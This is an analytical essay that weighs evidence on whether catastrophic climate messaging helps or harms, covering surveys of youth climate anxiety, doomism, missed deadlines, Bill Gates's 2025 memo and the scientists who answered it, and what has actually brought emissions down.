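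Legal Planet's *A Crisis in Climate Communications* (2025), written as wildfires burned in Los Angeles, argues that the words matter even if they don't inspire anyone to act. This is reasonable, because a description can be accurate whether or not it persuades people. The point also applies to Shellenberger's side of the argument, since an apocalyptic claim, if false, would still be false even if an experiment showed that it increased donations.

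### Distress among the young

The best-known evidence on how young people feel about climate change comes from a survey led by Caroline Hickman, a psychotherapist at the University of Bath. The survey, published in 2021 as *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government responses to climate change*, covered 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, 1,000 from each of ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, 75% said the future was frightening, and 56% agreed that humanity is doomed.

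About 45% of the young people surveyed said their feelings about climate change negatively affected their daily life, meaning they reported trouble in at least one area, such as sleeping, concentrating, studying or having fun. These answers are a sign of distress, but they don't show that 45% had an anxiety disorder, because the researchers didn't ask how clinically severe the trouble was.

The figures also varied widely among the ten countries. About three-quarters of young people in India and the Philippines said their daily lives were affected, compared with roughly a quarter in Britain and the United States. This pattern fits better with direct experience of heat, floods and typhoons than with catastrophic framing as the main cause. If framing were the main cause, one might expect the highest figures in Britain, where Extinction Rebellion began. However, people in different countries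 may also answer survey questions differently.

Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *Climate emotions, thoughts, and plans among US adolescents and young adults*, surveyed 15,793 people in the same age range from every state. About 38% said their feelings about climate change affected their daily lives, a higher share than among the Americans in Hickman's survey. Those who reported more kinds of severe weather where they lived tended to be more distressed. Distress may have increased since 2021, but the two surveys recruited people differently, so the comparison is rough.

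Neither survey can show that frightening messages caused the distress, because people can give the same answer for different reasons. Of three teenagers who say they sleep badly because of climate change, one may have lost her home in a flood, another may be angry that his government is doing so little, and the third may have seen a video claiming that billions of people will die. Only the third would be evidence for Shellenberger's claim.

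The causes are also hard to separate in principle. Hickman and colleagues found that young people who thought their government was failing them were more distressed. Government inaction may upset people, or anxious people may judge governments more harshly. Activists who predict catastrophe also usually blame governments for it, so a teenager may have learned both beliefs from the same speech.

Ogunbode and colleagues (2022) come closer to measuring the role of the media in *Climate anxiety, wellbeing and pro-environmental action*, a study of 12,246 people in 32 countries. People who saw more information about the effects of climate change were more anxious about it. Anxious people reported worse mental wellbeing in 31 countries, but they were more likely to behave in environmentally friendly ways in 24 countries and to take part in activism in 12.

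This gives some support to the view that coverage contributes to distress. But anxious people may also look for more news about what they fear, and the study did not distinguish exaggerated from accurate coverage. The results for behaviour also complicate the idea that anxiety simply paralyses people, because it may make a person both sleep worse and campaign more.

Researchers could test whether catastrophic framing harms children by randomly assigning schools to lessons that present the same facts in different ways and following the pupils for several months. Without such evidence, the general claim that alarm has increased anxiety and depression is unproven, though it is plausible that some children suffer, as Lauren Jeffrey did.

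### "It's too late"

Nordgren (2021), in *Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change*, describes several writers who believe that disaster is now unavoidable. Jem Bendell, a British scholar of sustainability, expects an "inevitable near-term social collapse" and wants people to prepare for it practically and psychologically. The American writer Roy Scranton thinks people must learn to live, and die, in a world that warming has ruined.

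Not all of these writers advise giving up. Bendell thinks people should still reduce emissions as much as they can, although he doubts it will work. Brian Heatley, who works for a British green think tank, thinks dangerous warming is almost inevitable and wants equal effort on cutting emissions and adapting. The philosopher Thom Brooks expects an eventual environmental catastrophe but says this doesn't make people's efforts pointless.

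Someone who tells a pollster that it is "too late" might mean that it is too late to prevent all harm, to stay below 1.5 degrees throughout the century, or to affect how hot the world becomes. Only the first two are true, so answers to such questions need careful reading.

Only a minority of people seem to believe that nothing can be done. In surveys by researchers at Yale and George Mason universities, roughly one American in seven has agreed that it is too late to do anything about global warming. In a 2021 poll by Ipsos and the consultancy Futerra covering 27 countries, about one person in five under 35 thought it was too late to fix climate change, a higher share than among older people. Far more of Hickman's respondents agreed that "humanity is doomed". Some may have meant it literally, and others may have been expressing despair or anger.

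Marlon and colleagues (2019), in *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization*, surveyed Americans about how hope and doubt relate to action. People who doubted that humans could solve the problem were less likely to support climate policies or take political action, but those who thought humanity could solve it and doubted that it would do enough were more likely to do both. Hope was associated with more support for action when it was based on what people could achieve, and with less when people expected God or nature to take care of the problem.

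These findings suggest that pessimism about the future does less damage than a feeling of helplessness. But they are correlations, and causation could run the other way. A person who doesn't want to pay a carbon tax may find it convenient to say that nothing can be done.

In another American survey, *The Role of Emotion in Global Warming Policy Support and Opposition*, Smith and Leiserowitz (2014) found that worry, interest and hope were strongly linked to support for climate policy. Fear was a weaker predictor once these feelings were taken into account. Worry tends to keep a person's attention on a problem that might still be solved, so it may be more useful to campaigners than fear.

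### A few minutes and many years

The typical experiment measures how people react immediately after a single short message. Goldwert and colleagues tried to follow up with participants two weeks later, but only a quarter responded, too few to show whether the effects had lasted. Voelkel compared such messages to a session of physical therapy, which can show what needs to change but does not fix anything permanently.

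What repeated coverage could do depends heavily on how quickly the effect of each message fades. Suppose that a message raises support for a policy by one point and that people see a similar message every week. Support will settle about two points higher if half of the accumulated effect wears off each week, but about ten points higher if only a tenth does. The same arithmetic applies to anxiety. It assumes that every message has the same effect, but people may become numb to repetition or increasingly distressed by it.

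Another difficulty is that most participants had probably seen years of worrying climate news by 2022, when the 63-country experiment began. That includes people in the control group, who read a passage of literature instead of the gloomy message. The experiment therefore estimated the effect of one more frightening message, and could not estimate how people would think and feel if they had never seen any.

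People outside experiments also choose what to read. A participant paid to finish a gloomy article will finish it, but at home the same person might stop reading or spend the evening looking for more like it. Frightening news may therefore lose some readers altogether and reach others far more often than any researcher would allow.

Experiments on isolated individuals also miss social effects. If a speech about extinction left 999 listeners unmoved or mildly discouraged but inspired one to found a movement that changed a law, its average effect would look like a failure. Another speech could please most of its audience but turn one influential politician against the cause.

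## Whether talk of catastrophe helps or harms climate policy

Experiments can show how individual readers react to a message, but researchers cannot randomise the campaigns, elections and negotiations that produce laws and budgets. The argument over whether alarm helps or harms climate policy therefore relies on historical examples. Each side has examples it prefers to cite, and even an accurate example may not support the general claim that people draw from it.

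### The case for alarm

The American journalist David Wallace-Wells has made the best-known case for frightening people about climate change. His 2019 book *The Uninhabitable Earth* describes the worst that warming might do, and he defended its tone that year in a *New York Times* essay, "Time to Panic". He argued that complacency is a much bigger political problem than fatalism. Most Americans accepted that the climate was changing, but in one poll a majority would not pay even $10 a month to address it. He also thought that people who never hear about the worst cases mistake the middle ones for the worst.

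Surveys support Wallace-Wells's view that fatalism is uncommon, since only about one American in seven says it is too late to act. But fear may not cure complacency. As precedents for useful alarm, he cited books including Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), which was about pesticides and which some reviewers called alarmist. Ten years later the United States banned most uses of DDT. Carson's success shows that a frightening book can help change the law, but she was asking one government to restrict particular chemicals that farmers could replace, and no single government can do the same for fossil fuels.

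Another argument for alarm is that voters are entitled to know when scientists believe a catastrophe is possible, whether the news spurs them to act or depresses them. In their reply to Burgess, Kemp and colleagues wrote that "democracies require honest, open, and accurate scientific communication", and that soothing falsehoods can also lead to dangerous policies. This duty of honesty is hard to dispute, but it also requires scientists to say how likely the catastrophe is, or that nobody knows, a standard that Roger Hallam's claim of six billion deaths doesn't meet.

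Kemp and colleagues also cite research on nuclear war as a precedent. In 1983 Carl Sagan and other American scientists calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter". Kemp and colleagues say this research strengthened popular and international efforts at disarmament.

Pielke disagrees, quoting Lawrence Badash, a historian of nuclear weapons. Badash wrote that the Reagan White House managed to "co-opt nuclear winter" by claiming that its arms build-up was preventing a nuclear winter, so the scientists "failed in their goal of political action". The dates are also evidence against a large effect on the American public, since up to a million people marched in New York for a nuclear freeze in June 1982, more than a year before the nuclear winter research came out.

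The Soviet side is more favourable to Kemp and colleagues. Mikhail Gorbachev, who signed a treaty with Reagan in 1987 to scrap a whole class of missiles, later said that the nuclear winter models had been a great stimulus to act. Politicians' accounts of their own motives are weak evidence, and Gorbachev also had an economic motive, since the Soviet Union could not afford the arms race. The precedent supports the modest claim that a grim finding can encourage an existing movement and give a willing leader one more reason to act.

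### "Existential" in the World Court

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the highest court of the United Nations, gave an advisory opinion on what international law requires states to do about climate change. The judges described climate change as an "urgent and existential threat" and, near the end, as an existential problem that "imperils all forms of life and the very health of our planet".

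Their unanimous legal findings are much drier. Climate treaties impose binding obligations, and under customary law every state must take care to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that breaches these obligations may have to stop, promise not to do it again and make full reparation. But a country seeking reparation must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its own losses. Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere (2025) explain in *ICJ* that the opinion largely applies existing law. It does not bind states, although lawyers can cite it in other courts.

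The judges use the word "existential" in their account of the science and in their closing remarks, but not in these findings. The legal threshold is "significant harm", which is far less than a threat to human survival, so they could have reached the same conclusions without the word. The phrase about all forms of life goes beyond the IPCC reports they said they mainly relied on.

Fear may have mattered more in getting the case to court. The campaign for the opinion began in 2019 with law students from Pacific islands, and some governments told the judges that climate change threatened the existence of their states, which is literally true for low-lying atolls. The case is reasonable evidence that people who could lose their country will organise to save it, but not that predicting the end of humanity moves anyone else to act.

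### Deadlines that pass

Critics of alarm often begin with a 1989 warning by Noel Brown, who directed the New York office of the UN Environment Programme. Shellenberger described the warning to Congress. The original Associated Press report, which Truth or Fiction reproduces, opened with the warning that rising seas could wipe out entire nations "if the global warming trend is not reversed by the year 2000". Brown also expected crop failures and an exodus of "eco-refugees". According to Snopes' *Did UN Official Say Nations Would Vanish If Global Warming Not Reversed*, Brown was not a climate scientist, and websites that deny climate change often use the story to portray climate scientists as alarmist and wrong.

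Brown set no date for the floods, so the story is a poor example of a failed prediction. However, his ten-year limit for controlling the greenhouse effect does seem to have been wrong, because policy and cheaper technology have lowered the expected warming well after that limit expired.

A later deadline has held up better. In 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote in *Nature* that the world had three years to safeguard the climate. They warned that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising after 2020, or even stayed level. When the three years were up, Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked what people should conclude. Six years later, emissions are still rising and researchers no longer consider it plausible that warming will never exceed 1.5 degrees, so the warning was close to correct for that goal.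 But the other Paris goal, to stay well below 2 degrees, may still be within reach with rapid cuts.

*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) gives the most thorough criticism of the deadline and traces how it arose. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. Policymakers turned this into a temperature limit, scientists turned the limit into a carbon budget, and people then converted the budget into the time left before it ran out. The IPCC expected warming to reach 1.5 degrees between 2030 and 2052, which was 12 to 34 years away, and headline writers used the lower figure.

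That lower end now looks accurate, since under current policies the world passes 1.5 degrees around 2030. But the headlines were wrong to suggest that catastrophe begins on that date. Asayama and colleagues call this idea an illusory cliff edge and predict that it will undermine climate science when the expected disaster doesn't happen.

They also worry that politicians under time pressure may be tempted to move the deadline, for example by letting the temperature pass 1.5 degrees and promising to bring it down later. Politicians may also be tempted to cool the planet with sprayed particles instead of reducing emissions. This would delay the warming, but if nobody then removed the carbon dioxide, the spraying would have to continue indefinitely. Focusing on a single number can also lead people to neglect other considerations, such as whether a policy is fair.

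People respond less to warnings after repeated false alarms, at least in experiments with weather forecasts. But it is unclear how much the climate deadlines have reduced credibility, because none of these examples includes a measure of public trust before and after the date passed. Some people may not have noticed the dates. The IPCC stated that emissions had to peak by 2025 to give a realistic chance of holding warming to 1.5 degrees, but the Tyndall Centre reports a survey in which British members of parliament and the public both thought there was more time.

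Some evidence also favours deadlines. The University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action* describes an experiment with more than 1,000 people in which deadline messages appeared to build support. However, participants saw the message before the deadline, and the critics' objection is about what happens after it passes.

### Coercion

A more serious charge is that fear of catastrophe leads to cruelty. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade. Burgess and colleagues argue that such predictions helped persuade several countries to adopt forced sterilisation and abortion. They cite China's one-child policy, which they say led to as many as 100 million coerced abortions. They add that fascist movements have used fears of environmental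 disaster to promote eugenics and oppose immigration and aid.

Fear of population growth did contribute to coercive population control, but it was only one of the causes. India sterilised about eight million people in a year during the Emergency of 1975-77, when Indira Gandhi had suspended civil liberties and postponed elections. Voters removed her once elections resumed. China's leaders never had to face voters. Many other governments worried about population growth and responded by offering contraception to people who wanted it. The precedent shows that an authoritarian government can use a frightening forecast to justify coercion, and that the victims suffer even if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

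So far, climate alarm has produced nothing comparable. Asayama and colleagues feared that declaring a climate emergency could help justify authoritarian rule, but when the British Parliament declared one in 2019, the government gained no new powers. Kemp and colleagues recommend that ordinary citizens deliberate together about extreme risks, which they think would guard against dangerous responses.

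Burgess and colleagues also mention Sri Lanka, where a 2021 government ban on synthetic fertilisers and pesticides worsened an economic crisis. Gates has since told what seems to be the same story, about an unnamed country that banned fertiliser to cut emissions. But Burgess and colleagues say the Sri Lankan government was worried about pollution, and it was also short of foreign currency to pay for imports. The ban is therefore a good example of the harm rash environmental policy can do, but weak evidence that climate alarm is harmful.

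### Bill Gates's memo

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has spent billions of dollars on clean energy and on health in poor countries. On 28 October 2025, two weeks before the UN climate summit in Brazil, he published a 17-page memo. Axios described it as a shift in his public position (*Bill Gates urges UN climate summit to refocus on improving lives*, 2025).

Gates (2025), in *Three tough truths about climate*, rejects what he calls the doomsday view, that climate change will "decimate civilization" within a few decades. He says climate change will have serious consequences, especially in the poorest countries, but "it will not lead to humanity's demise", and people will be able to live and thrive in most places. He expects two to three degrees of warming by 2100.

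The view he describes in these sentences is about civilisation, but his firmest statement is about extinction. Ord's and Halstead's estimates support him on extinction, though the risk they estimate is very low, not zero. They are much less informative about whether states could fail across a large part of the world.

Most of the memo is about money. Aid to poor countries was never more than 1% of rich countries' budgets and is now shrinking. Gavi, the fund that buys vaccines for poor countries, will have 25% less for the next five years than for the last five. It has spent $22 billion since 2000 and prevented 19 million deaths, or about $1,200 a life. Gates wants every climate project to be assessed in a similar way. He writes that "development is adaptation", and thinks the best ways to protect people from a warmer climate include better seeds, better health care and faster growth.

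He blames the doomsday outlook for diverting resources from such work. For example, he says shareholders have pressed development banks to stop financing fossil fuels, which made it harder for poor countries to get cheap loans for power stations and had almost no effect on global emissions. The claim about emissions is plausible. The 30 least developed countries have one-eighth of the world's people but produce only about a third of 1% of its output, so a few more power stations there would add very little to global emissions. But he gives no figures for how much money the pressure diverted, and shareholders could object to coal without believing that civilisation is about to end.

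The complaint about development lending is also older than the current alarm over climate change. The collapse in farming aid that John Briscoe described had happened by 2005, long before headlines said there were twelve years left to limit climate catastrophe.

### What the scientists answered

Covering Climate Now's *The Bill Gates Memo* (2025) transcribes an online event in which four climate scientists discussed the memo a week after it came out. Katharine Hayhoe agreed with Gates about extinction, saying she had never seen a scientific paper that claimed climate change would wipe out humanity this century or in the next couple of centuries. But she called his argument a straw man, because scientists were not saying that it would. Zeke Hausfather quoted Kate Marvel's remark that "we can do a lot better than not extinct". Daniel Swain objected that there are many bad outcomes between no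 problem and the end of the world.

The charge that Gates attacked a straw man is fair with regard to most climate scientists, but less fair with regard to his wider target. Activists had predicted billions of deaths, and three months earlier the judges of the World Court had written that climate change imperilled all forms of life.

Hayhoe objected mainly to the idea that climate change competes with poverty and disease. She said Gates imagined a row of buckets to fill, one for each problem, with climate change last. In her view, climate change is a hole in every bucket because it makes the other problems worse. The comparison doesn't settle how to spend the next dollar. More aid for hunger or disease may help sooner than action on climate change if aid is cheap and climate change is worsening those problems slowly, but climate change has to be addressed if its effects keep growing.

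Hausfather had more sympathy for Gates, and called recent cuts to American aid a catastrophe. But he denied that spending less on climate change would free up money for vaccines. The world had spent about $2 trillion on clean energy in the previous year, mostly in middle-income countries, and a government that cut support for renewables would not send the savings to health clinics abroad. He accepted that some of the money spent on cutting emissions in the poorest countries might do more good if it went to adaptation or disease control.

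Bill Gates is right to compare spending on solar panels and vaccines within a fixed aid budget, where money for one can displace money for the other. Outside such a budget, the trade-off seems to mostly disappear. The Trump administration, for example, cut foreign aid and climate programmes at the same time, and according to The Independent, Gates said his own funding for both climate and health was increasing.

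In *Nature*, Mann (2025), a climate scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, called the supposed conflict between climate action and health "a provable fallacy". Gates had told Axios that he would accept another tenth of a degree of warming if it meant an end to malaria, and Mann replied that warming helps spread the disease.

Gates would have a case for accepting an extra tenth of a degree of warming in exchange for ending malaria, although nobody can offer him that trade. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. Carleton and colleagues' projection for the end of the century works out to roughly 200,000 extra deaths a year for each tenth of a degree, even under RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario. That figure includes only deaths from heat and cold, so it leaves out the effects of extra warming on harvests, storms and everything else.

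Gates also says that climate change will not be the biggest threat to poor people. He puts deaths from poverty-related health problems at about 8 million a year. The same projection implies 7.3 million temperature-related deaths a year in 2100, but only under a scenario that is now implausible, so he is probably right for the coming decades. As Swain pointed out, though, climate change will make up a larger share of the remaining problems as people escape poverty and disease.

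Others welcomed the memo. Hulme, a Cambridge geographer who co-wrote the paper on deadlines with Asayama, said in *Three Tough Truths About Climate* that he fully agreed and had been making similar points for years. Abramson (2025), dean of Columbia University's climate school, argued that people need hope to keep acting on the climate. A note added to her article disclosed that Gates is a major donor to the school and that she had advised one of his investment funds.

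### Against doom, for different reasons

In Harvard Gazette's *Forget ‘doomers.’ Warming can be stopped, top climate scientist says* (2024), the climate scientist Michael Mann says he opposes doomism because the science doesn't justify it. He likes to quote his friend Stephen Schneider, who said that "end of the world" and "good for you" were the two least likely outcomes of climate change. Mann also thinks doomism has the same effect as denial, since people who believe it is too late have no reason to act. He says oil-producing states such as Saudi Arabia and Russia benefit from this hopelessness.

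His own numbers show how hard it is to get the tone right. He writes that a retreat from climate policy could plausibly cause four to five degrees of warming by the end of the century. Even in the new scenario where governments roll back their policies, the central estimate is 3.3 degrees and the top of the range is 4.4. Four degrees is a realistic worst case, but five now looks very unlikely by 2100.

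The data scientist Hannah Ritchie argues in *Not the End of the World* (2024) that doomsday claims are often untrue, make scientists look foolish when nothing happens on the predicted date, and leave people paralysed. She felt hopeless as a student, but long-term data on poverty, child deaths and clean energy changed her mind. She now thinks people can solve climate change if they work at it.

Ted Nordhaus, Shellenberger's former partner, goes further than either of them. He said in 2025 that he had once expected about five degrees of warming by the end of the century but was no longer a catastrophist. He noticed that when projections fell towards three degrees, many advocates stayed just as alarmed. He also thinks that wealth, infrastructure and preparation affect the damage from extreme weather far more than warming does. Mann wants people to stop believing in doom so that they will push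 harder for rapid cuts, whereas Nordhaus thinks the case for rapid, costly cuts rested partly on that belief, so their shared dislike of apocalyptic language is little guide to how urgent they think the problem is.

### "GOOD RIDDANCE"

On 17 May 2026, a month after the scenario developers judged SSP5-8.5 implausible, President Trump wrote on social media that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Climate scientists replied, Eos reported, that RCP8.5 had never been a forecast and that many of them had questioned its plausibility for years.

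The new high scenario assumes that governments abandon their climate policies, and Hausfather and colleagues noted the irony that Trump's administration was rolling back climate policy, restricting new clean energy and ordering coal plants to stay open despite their cost. They also noted that the IPCC now expects more harm from a given amount of warming than it used to. A lower temperature forecast therefore reduces the expected damage by less than one might think.

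Trump's post is the best recent example of alarm backfiring. Hundreds of papers had presented an extreme scenario as business as usual, so when scientists retired it, he could draw a false conclusion from a genuine correction. But Trump had called climate change a hoax long before this, and it would be hard to show that the scenario reduced support for climate policy.

Reassurance was just as easy to exploit. Seven months earlier, Trump had praised Gates's memo as an admission of error, although Gates wrote in it that climate change was "a very important problem." Gates told Axios that Trump had misread the memo. "I didn't think the memo was going to convert the non-believers into believers," he said, according to The Independent.

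### What brought emissions down

If alarm has driven climate policy, its effects might show up in emissions. Global emissions are still rising, but emissions in many rich countries have fallen, and researchers have lowered their forecasts of future global emissions. Gates notes that, over a decade, the International Energy Agency cut its forecast for 2040 from 50 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to 30 billion.

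Shellenberger gives natural gas and nuclear power most of the credit for falling emissions in rich countries. He is right that gas was important in the United States. The government's energy statisticians found that between 2005 and 2017, the switch from coal to gas and the growth of carbon-free electricity reduced power-station emissions by about the same amount. Slower growth in demand also helped. Nearly all the growth in carbon-free electricity came from wind and solar. Nuclear output hardly changed, so although nuclear plants kept American emissions from being higher, they did little to reduce them in those years.

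France built most of its reactors after the 1973 oil shock for energy security, because it had little oil or coal of its own. This supports Shellenberger's view that countries can cut emissions without being frightened about the climate. The shale gas boom also supports his view, but it depended on government too. Shellenberger himself argued in 2011, with Ted Nordhaus, that federal research had made the boom possible.

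Solar power has a similar history. Hausfather and colleagues, drawing on a book by the energy researcher Gregory Nemet, describe how Bell Labs developed early solar cells in the 1950s and the US energy department supported them in the 1970s. Subsidies in Japan and Germany then created a market in the 1990s and 2000s, and huge Chinese investment pushed prices down further. Hausfather and colleagues argue that cheap technology is partly a product of policy, so people can't credit the technology while dismissing the policy.

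Germany's solar subsidies complicate Shellenberger's criticism of environmental activists. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens greatly expanded the subsidies in 2000 and also agreed to close the country's nuclear reactors. The Greens had grown partly out of the anti-nuclear movement. The activists he criticises therefore helped to make solar power cheap for everyone while depriving Germany of a large source of clean electricity.

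Climate laws have also reduced emissions. Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser compared 133 countries between 1999 and 2016 and estimated that climate laws had prevented 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, about one year's global total. Countries that pass such laws may differ from others in ways the comparison missed, so the figure is approximate. Hausfather and colleagues add that expected emissions would probably have fallen even without the Paris Agreement, because clean energy was getting cheaper.

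The effect of protest is harder to measure. Marc Fabel and colleagues used mobile phone data to estimate how many young people from each part of Germany joined the school strikes that Greta Thunberg inspired. Where more of them took part, the Greens later won a larger share of the vote, perhaps because children influenced their parents. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed Britons before and after Just Stop Oil, a disruptive protest group, blocked London's orbital motorway in 2022. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group.

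Winning votes and sympathy does not by itself cut emissions, and protesters' influence on policy is easy to overstate. Britain adopted its legal target of net zero emissions in June 2019, two months after Extinction Rebellion occupied parts of central London. But the government had asked its advisers about such a target in October 2018, before the group's public launch, so the protests did not start the process, though they may have made the law easier to pass.

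The alarm of 2018 and 2019 also cannot explain most of the fall in solar prices or the American shift to gas, because both came earlier. People had already worried about the climate for decades, and some of that worry contributed to the German subsidies and the early climate laws. The record shows that public concern can help to produce useful policy, but it provides little evidence that the concern had to be about extinction or the end of civilisation.

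### Competition with other dangers

Halstead raises a different concern, the neglect of other global catastrophic risks. He asks readers to imagine that only a few hundred people thought climate change important, that philanthropists spent a few million dollars a year on it instead of $10 billion, and that society spent a million instead of a trillion. The international bodies responsible for it would either not exist or have the budget of a McDonald's restaurant. He wrote in 2022 that other global catastrophic risks were in that position or worse. He therefore thinks an extra dollar or career would do more good against engineered viruses, advanced AI or nuclear war than against climate change.

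The trillion-dollar figure exaggerates the contrast, because much of that money pays for power stations and cars that people would need in some form anyway. Comparing philanthropic spending is fairer, and climate change still receives thousands of times as much. But a difference in spending doesn't show that one cause took money from another. Halstead himself wants the other risks to receive as much attention as climate change, without climate change receiving less.

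Attention to climate change can harm work on pandemics or nuclear weapons only if they compete for something limited. Psychologists have proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that worrying more about one danger makes them worry less about others. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed 1,858 Britons in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that the COVID-19 pandemic had reduced their concern about climate change.

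Matthew Sisco and colleagues distinguished worry from attention. People paid less attention to climate change during the pandemic, but those who became more worried about the virus tended to become more worried about the climate too. This suggests that worry may not be limited in the same way as news coverage and conversation.

Both studies asked whether a pandemic pushes out climate change. Halstead worries about the reverse, and a slow problem that stays in the news for decades may not push out other problems the way a sudden emergency does. The competition is clearest for people with a fixed sum to give away or a single career to choose, and Halstead was writing for them.
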